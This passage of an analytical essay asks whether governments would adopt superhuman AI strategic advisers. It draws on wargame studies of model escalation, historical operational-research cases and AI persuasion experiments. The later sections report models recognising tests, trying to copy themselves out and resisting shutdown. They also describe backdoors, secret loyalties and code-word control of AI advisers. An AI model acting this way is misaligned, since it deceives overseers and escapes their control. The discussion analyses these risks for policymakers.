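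The test also differed greatly from work in a headquarters. A real system that was wrong half the time would soon be withdrawn, and a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is nearly always right, presumably because they stop checking. No lives depended on whether the cadets identified aircraft correctly, and no superior had ordered them to follow the software.

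In a 2025 experiment, Paul Lushenko asked military participants directly about their trust in AI. He used a conjoint design, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Kahn and colleagues summarise this experiment and a 2024 survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as finding that some people in the military trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how to use and supervise it. Attitudes towards an imaginary system may be a poor guide to how the same people would respond to a real recommendation under time pressure.

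### Models in simulated crises

Elbaum and Panter studied what a language model recommends in a crisis, using a wargame from earlier research by Rivera and colleagues. The model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days and chooses each country's actions from 27 options, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues had found that all five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly.

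Elbaum and Panter deliberately used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten simulations for each of several simple changes. Some changes added a short instruction, and others lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are:

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 |
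| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

The last instruction cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, though it added fewer than 50 words to the original instructions of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control the models' tendency to escalate.

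The same result is also a reason for caution. If a sentence or two of instructions can more than halve the aggression in a model's advice, a staff officer who wants a particular answer can word the instructions to get it, and readers of the advice might never see them. Enthoven's table of Soviet deaths and factories gave McNamara similar power to steer an argument, but Air Force officers could at least see which columns it had.

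Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and counted how often the models chose to attack civilian targets. All three sometimes did, but LLaMA averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. A ministry that switches suppliers may therefore unintentionally change the advice it gets on legal and moral questions.

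Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and the versions that armed forces use may behave differently. A larger problem is that neither study measured whether the models made good decisions. Drinkall does not claim that his crises had a correct answer, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game has no way to measure whether a country achieved its aims. A country could therefore get an excellent escalation score by giving in to every demand.

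## What the cases imply for superhuman strategic advice

Simulated crises show what a language model would recommend, but not whether a government would listen. History is better evidence on that point, because real governments had to accept or refuse the advice they received. Nine cases compare as follows:

| Case | Decision | When results showed | Analysts' sponsor | What the institution would lose | Could the recipient check? | Delay before action |
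|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth charges, 1941–42 | A weapon setting | Within months | The commander who gave the order | Almost nothing | Yes, by simple arithmetic | About 11 months, largely for new equipment |
| Convoy size, 1942–43 | Sailing orders | Within months | The Admiralty | Some speed and port capacity | Yes, from two years of losses | About 6 months, including the study |
| City bombing, 1942 | Main use of the bomber force | After years | None with Churchill's ear | The RAF's main mission | Not the effect on morale | The government never accepted the critics' case |
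| French railways, 1944 | Bombers' targets for three months | Weeks for accuracy, months for effect | The invasion's air commander | Time for the bomber chiefs' own plans | In part, by trial raids | 2 months to a decision, 4 to final approval |
| US bomber bases, 1951–53 | Where bombers would refuel | Never, as no war came | The US Air Force | Very little | Only the reasoning | 2½ years, including the study |
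| Attrition in Vietnam, 1967–68 | How to fight the ground war | Slowly | The Secretary of Defense | The commander's whole strategy | In part | About 11 months, and only after the Tet offensive |
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1966–68 | Whether to continue | Weeks for the oil raids, years for the rest | The Secretary of Defense | A bargaining chip and the President's reputation | In part | 19 months to a partial halt, 26 to a full one |
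| Prediction market, 2010–20 | Whether to cite its forecasts | Within months | A research agency | Senior analysts' standing | Its accuracy, but not its reasons | Hardly any use in ten years |
| Maven, from 2017 | Which targets to attack | Within hours or days | The commands that use it | Very little | In part, target by target | About 7 years to spread across the commands |

Depth-charge settings and convoy sizes changed fairly quickly. In both cases the analysts worked for the institution that gave the order, and it had to sacrifice little to follow their advice. RAND's study of bomber bases had the same advantages. The study took a long time, but the Air Force accepted its main conclusion within a year of seeing the first version.

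How easily advice could be checked seems to have mattered less. The Air Force took RAND's advice although no war ever tested it, and hardly anybody cited the prediction market's forecasts even though their accuracy was on record. These are only patterns, because nine cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes. Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations.

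Ministers who badly wanted to strike at Germany had a reason to prefer the more hopeful estimate of bombing, so wartime urgency did not settle the British dispute over it. The same urgency helped Blackett's case for larger convoys because they gave the Navy something it already wanted. A desperate government will act quickly on some advice, but not necessarily the better advice.

Formal authority failed in Vietnam for a different reason. McNamara agreed with his analysts, but he did not command the army in the field and could not stop the bombing himself. When the decision was his, as with the Army's extra supply units, he followed their recommendation. Johnson had the authority he needed, but he had no way to stop without appearing to lose, and the analysts could not offer him one.

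### The argument for quick adoption

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks governments would have strong reasons to use superhuman advisers. He set out his case in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast. An argument for quick adoption along these lines needs five premises:

1. The AI's advice is better than that of the best human advisers.
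2. Leaders can tell that it is better.
3. The advice offers leaders something they want.
4. Their organisations can carry it out.
5. Rivals punish governments that delay.

Someone might think each of the first four premises is 80 per cent likely, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true would then be about 41 per cent. The fifth premise gives leaders a reason to work harder on the three before it. If competition raised each of those three to 90 per cent, the chance would rise to 58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how every step of an argument can be plausible while the conclusion remains close to even odds.

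### Better gambles are still gambles

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, doubts that even a perfect intelligence could win easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, he points out that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If an army can attack by either of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, a defender who can guard only one will guard the wrong road half the time, however clever his adviser is.

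Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where their main attack would come. But if British and French generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the German plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots at first, which a determined enemy would look for.

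Advice that only improves the odds is still worth having, because a government that wins 65 per cent of its gambles will do much better over the years than one that wins half. Generals seldom choose at random, so an AI that noticed their habits could win more than half the time.

Many hard decisions also involve no opponent trying to outguess the government. Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. If a pandemic that costly had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, spending $100 billion a year to prevent it would break even. But human experts had already given governments much of this advice. As Shulman says, many people who studied pandemics knew that another was likely, and coronaviruses were a well-known danger. The example shows that governments could have decided much better, but it also suggests that a lack of good advice was not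 their main problem.

Shulman accepts that an AI would have limited experience to learn from, because there is only one world economy, whereas a program can play millions of games of Go. He still expects superhuman forecasters to do much better than today's economists. That seems reasonable, since some people are already more skilled at forecasting than others.

### Knowing that the advice is better

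Shulman thinks a president or party leader could rely on an AI adviser that political allies had built or checked, and act on its advice while much of the public still doubted it. Developers could test the system's methods on questions with known answers and then apply them to harder ones. They could also train an AI to deceive its examiners, to see whether their rules of good reasoning would expose the deception.

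This kind of testing suits short forecasts, but strategic decisions are too rare for it. A statistician would need to watch about 70 gambles to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that an adviser wins 65 per cent of them rather than 50. No president faces 70 comparable crises, so he would have to infer the AI's skill at war and diplomacy from its success at other tasks. But leaders choose generals on much thinner records, so it would be odd to hold the AI to a higher standard.

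Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered a group of technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an AI adviser could slow decisions. But they also saw a danger that an analyst might hesitate to contradict it, which one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the meeting.

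The experts were right to ask questions, because the assistant was imaginary and had no record. People who had used a real one every day for two years would probably ask fewer. Many officials are now getting that kind of experience. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), 1.5 million people at the Pentagon were using GenAI.mil by June 2026. Drafting a report with GenAI.mil teaches an official something about how reliable the software is, but very little about how well it judges what a foreign government will do.

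Some national security leaders think belief is a harder problem than information. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) quote one in *AI and International Security*: "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." They wrote the paper at OpenAI, which would gain if the gap closed, but the remark fits the historical record, since Johnson had plenty of information about the bombing.

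### What leaders want

Shulman's adviser would start from the leader's own aims. In 2020 it would have told President Trump that a faster vaccine would improve his chances of re-election, and shown him which officials and rules were delaying it. Good policy also served the leader's interests in that case, at least until the election, but it did not in Vietnam. If Johnson had asked in 1967 how to avoid being the President who lost the war, the best answer might have been to keep fighting until he left office, and a superhuman adviser might only have helped him do that more skilfully.

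Shulman also expects officials to use the AI's advice to protect themselves from blame. A local official who discovers a new disease may play it down because he fears the fuss a warning would cause. If an AI that everyone trusts advises him to report it, he can do so and cite the advice later. Politicians could defend controversial decisions in the same way, and would look worse if they ignored the advice and things went wrong.

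This would probably work, but it would also protect people who follow bad advice. Suppose an official thinks his own plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and the AI's plan only 50. If his plan fails, he will get 10 units of blame, but if the AI's plan fails, he will get 4. His expected blame is 4 for his plan and 2 for the AI's, so he follows the AI even though he thinks its plan is less likely to succeed.

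The protection also depends on who trusts the AI. If half the country thinks the president's AI works for his party, citing it will impress mainly his supporters. Shulman proposes that each side have systems built or audited by people it trusts. He hopes these systems would sometimes tell their users unwelcome truths, and that their answers would converge.

They might well converge on facts. An AI could have estimated how much the bombing of North Vietnam reduced the flow of supplies, but not how many lives the United States should sacrifice to avoid a humiliating defeat. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about aims as well as results. Shulman's best reply is that disputes about values often rest on factual mistakes. McNamara feared, for instance, that a Northern victory would spread Communist influence in Asia. Better forecasts of that danger might have narrowed the dispute but would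 not have ended it.

Different offices would probably have different AIs. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a system will tend to reflect the assumptions of the agency that develops it, and that the Defense Department can afford better systems than the State Department. If each office had an AI tailored to it, a president could get excellent arguments for incompatible plans. In the Pentagon of the 1960s, each service similarly used studies to defend its own programme.

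*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some reason to hope for better. In its experiment, 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, and AI advice on average moved them away from their initial inclinations. A more flattering AI moved them less, but participants did not prefer flattery. However, unlike officials defending an agency's budget, they had no budget to protect, and nobody had hired the AI to take their side.

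### Departments that lag, leaders who go round them

Governments are often slow to adopt new technology, and AI seemed no different in *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob found that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. She blamed scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and legal requirements. Officials also had little to gain from trying something new and could get into trouble if it failed.

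Vaintrob expected the gap between companies' AI and the government's to widen. Suppose the usefulness of AI doubles every six months and the government is always a year behind. If companies' systems provide 4 units of usefulness today, the government's provide 1. A year later, companies have 16 and the government has 4, so the gap has grown from 3 units to 12 even though the delay is the same.

Public-sector employees have since caught up with private-sector employees in ordinary use of AI. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* reports a poll from the end of 2025, in which 43 per cent of public-sector employees and 41 per cent of private-sector employees said they used AI at least a few times a year. The public-sector figure was 28 per cent in mid-2024. Gallup, which conducted the poll, adds that the public sector still trails the leading private industries. These figures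 weaken only part of Vaintrob's case, because asking a chatbot a few questions a year is far from changing a policy on its advice.

The Pentagon is trying much harder than most departments to adopt AI quickly. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls it, gave every service, command and agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up. Officials had to rank the projects by speed and impact and report on them monthly. Hegseth also set up a team that can waive any obstacle not required by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Even so, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not approve a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work until the end of August 2026, after months of security testing. That was about a year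 after OpenAI won its Pentagon contract. Johnson's order extending PPBS to the civilian departments is also a warning, because it produced many documents but changed few decisions.

Shulman replies that AI would supply the labour a determined leader lacks. A president cannot find enough experts he trusts to follow a vaccine through every laboratory and committee. With AI he could have as many as he wanted, and they could tell him when a committee had gone home for the weekend without deciding. This is a real advantage over human analysts. G. M. Lawrence's work in South-east Asia, for example, stalled when his superiors called one statistician home.

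Some delays have little to do with a shortage of thinking. Coastal Command had to wait for a factory to make a pistol that would detonate depth charges at 25 feet, and McNamara had to deal with Congress. AI labour would not have shortened Coastal Command's wait much unless it could also run the factory, and it would not have helped McNamara much because it could not vote in Congress.

Shulman and Vaintrob could both be right if a president and a small staff used AI to work around departments that had not yet adopted it. Cherwell did something like this when he drafted orders for Churchill to sign. An AI could draft thousands of orders and check whether officials had obeyed them, and eventually it might carry them out itself. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or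 quietly delay it. Because the same officials delay both good plans and illegal ones, a leader who works around them to speed up good plans will usually also remove a check on illegal ones.

### Whether rivals punish delay

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memorandum in which Hegseth says that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI may pursue aims its users did not intend.

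Weisiger thinks the advantage of being first is smaller than this suggests. In Ukraine, both sides answered new drones with jamming and nets. An AI that gave one army an advantage would quickly become the other army's main target. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a country's most important interests. He adds that the United States had enough military strength in Iraq and Afghanistan but still could not impose the governments it wanted.

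The penalty for weaker planning could be more sudden. Pruet and colleagues imagine a plan that looks attractive for several moves and then goes badly wrong. If it fails on the sixth move, a government whose advisers can see only five moves ahead will adopt it. A rival that can see six can set such traps deliberately, so a small difference in planning could matter a great deal. This argument is only theoretical, and real politics seldom has a fixed sequence of moves, but it shows how a government could fall badly behind without noticing.

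Competition pushes governments to adopt better analysis most strongly when they can see the advantage it gives a rival. A commander will soon notice if the enemy finds targets faster, but a government whose alliances are going badly may not realize that its rival has better advice, and may blame its own diplomats instead. Even in a desperate war, Germany never set up an equivalent of operational research. Fear of rivals therefore seems likely to make governments buy AI systems and use them in targeting sooner, but it is a weaker reason to expect a president to accept an AI's advice about ending a war.

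### An adviser that can out-argue the experts

Enthoven's office needed about six weeks to answer Westmoreland's request for more troops, and Blackett spent weeks arguing with the Admiralty. An AI could write the analysis in minutes and answer each admiral's objections the same evening, and it might also be much better than human analysts at changing the admirals' minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI and others to people of varying skill. The best-prepared were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.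 These debaters could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Points by which they moved people | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted a speaker's persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised charity donations above those after a neutral conversation by more than three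 times as much as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm did.

Unlike these participants, a minister has staff who can check the claims, perhaps with an AI of their own. Knowledge also helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for an order signed at once than for a strategy that a government has to keep believing in for years. However, an AI adviser could repeat its case every day, which the study did not test.

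Even officials who agree with advice may not act on it. McNamara stopped believing in the bombing of North Vietnam long before it ended. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could get people to sign petitions and give money, but that its effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour.

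Human analysts took a long time to be believed. Persuasive skill would help an AI adviser with this, but it would help a bad adviser as much as a good one. A leader who notices that he always ends up agreeing with the AI has therefore learned very little about whether it is right.

### Whose side the adviser is on

Human advisers also had loyalties. Cherwell was Churchill's friend, and RAND depended on Air Force contracts. But officials knew this and could allow for it. An AI could have a wider range of loyalties, and officials would have fewer ways to discover them.

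The system may have learned the wrong aims in training. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that trust will replace ability as the main limit on military AI. Improving a system helps if it is not clever enough, but can make the results worse if it has learned to pursue the wrong thing. Testing may not reveal the problem, because models increasingly recognise tests. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. CNAS adds that researchers have seen models try to copy themselves to outside systems without permission and resist being shut down. The worst behaviour has mostly appeared in artificial experiments, but a general who hears that software has exceeded its authority anywhere will still want to know why it would not do so in his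 headquarters.

Someone may also have tampered with the system. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes several ways to do this. The crudest is to give a model a political bias, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would work for somebody else all the time. IAPS thinks current models are not yet capable of the most sophisticated scheming of this kind. But researchers have trained simple versions that escape tests based on a model's answers alone, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. The same paper mentions a widely available model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

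Shulman says the American military should worry that a contractor could give its AI a code word and the system would then work for the contractor. He also doubts that anyone can yet be sure a model from another company or country has the loyalties its makers claim. His argument that leaders need only an AI they trust therefore depends on a condition that is hard to meet.

He suggests using a weaker AI that the government does trust to question a stronger one. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 does. Such questioning would work well for a calculation like Williams's on depth charges, but much less well for the attack through the Ardennes, because no chain of reasoning could have proved that the Allies would react too slowly.

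A hidden loyalty is also more dangerous when every office uses the same model. Suppose five human advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of secretly serving someone else, and their loyalties are independent. The chance that at least three do is less than 1 per cent. Five copies of one model with the same 10 per cent chance would all be loyal or all be disloyal, so the chance of at least three being disloyal would be 10 per cent. Using several companies' models would help, as long as the same person had not tampered with all of them.

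The government has good reason to check whether an AI is secretly loyal to a company or a foreign state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the executive branch has no such reason to check for hidden loyalty to the executive. A president might be delighted with such an adviser and quick to follow its advice. Congress and the courts would have the most to fear from it but are badly placed to inspect it.

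### Acting quickly on bad advice

Governments have eagerly accepted poor analysis that suited them, such as Gouré's reports on Viet Cong morale. They could accept advice from a persuasive AI that had learned to please its users just as eagerly.

Vaintrob worries most about a government that does too little for years and then adopts AI in a rush after some disaster. Its agencies would have no time to train staff or test the systems, which would by then be more powerful. She therefore wants steady adoption now, with better testing, so that officials make their first mistakes while the consequences are still fairly small.

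How much checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of being wrong. Take an AI whose advice is right 90 per cent of the time. Following good advice at once gains 10 units, and following it after a three-month review gains 8. The review also catches half of the bad advice. The average results are:

| Cost of following bad advice | Act at once | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | +7.0 | +6.2 |
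| 100 units | −1.0 | +2.2 |

A depth-charge setting belongs in the first row because a command can easily reverse it, while a decision to start a war belongs in the second. A president who was used to accepting the AI's advice on smaller matters, and had found it right nine times out of ten, might not notice when a decision belonged in the second row.
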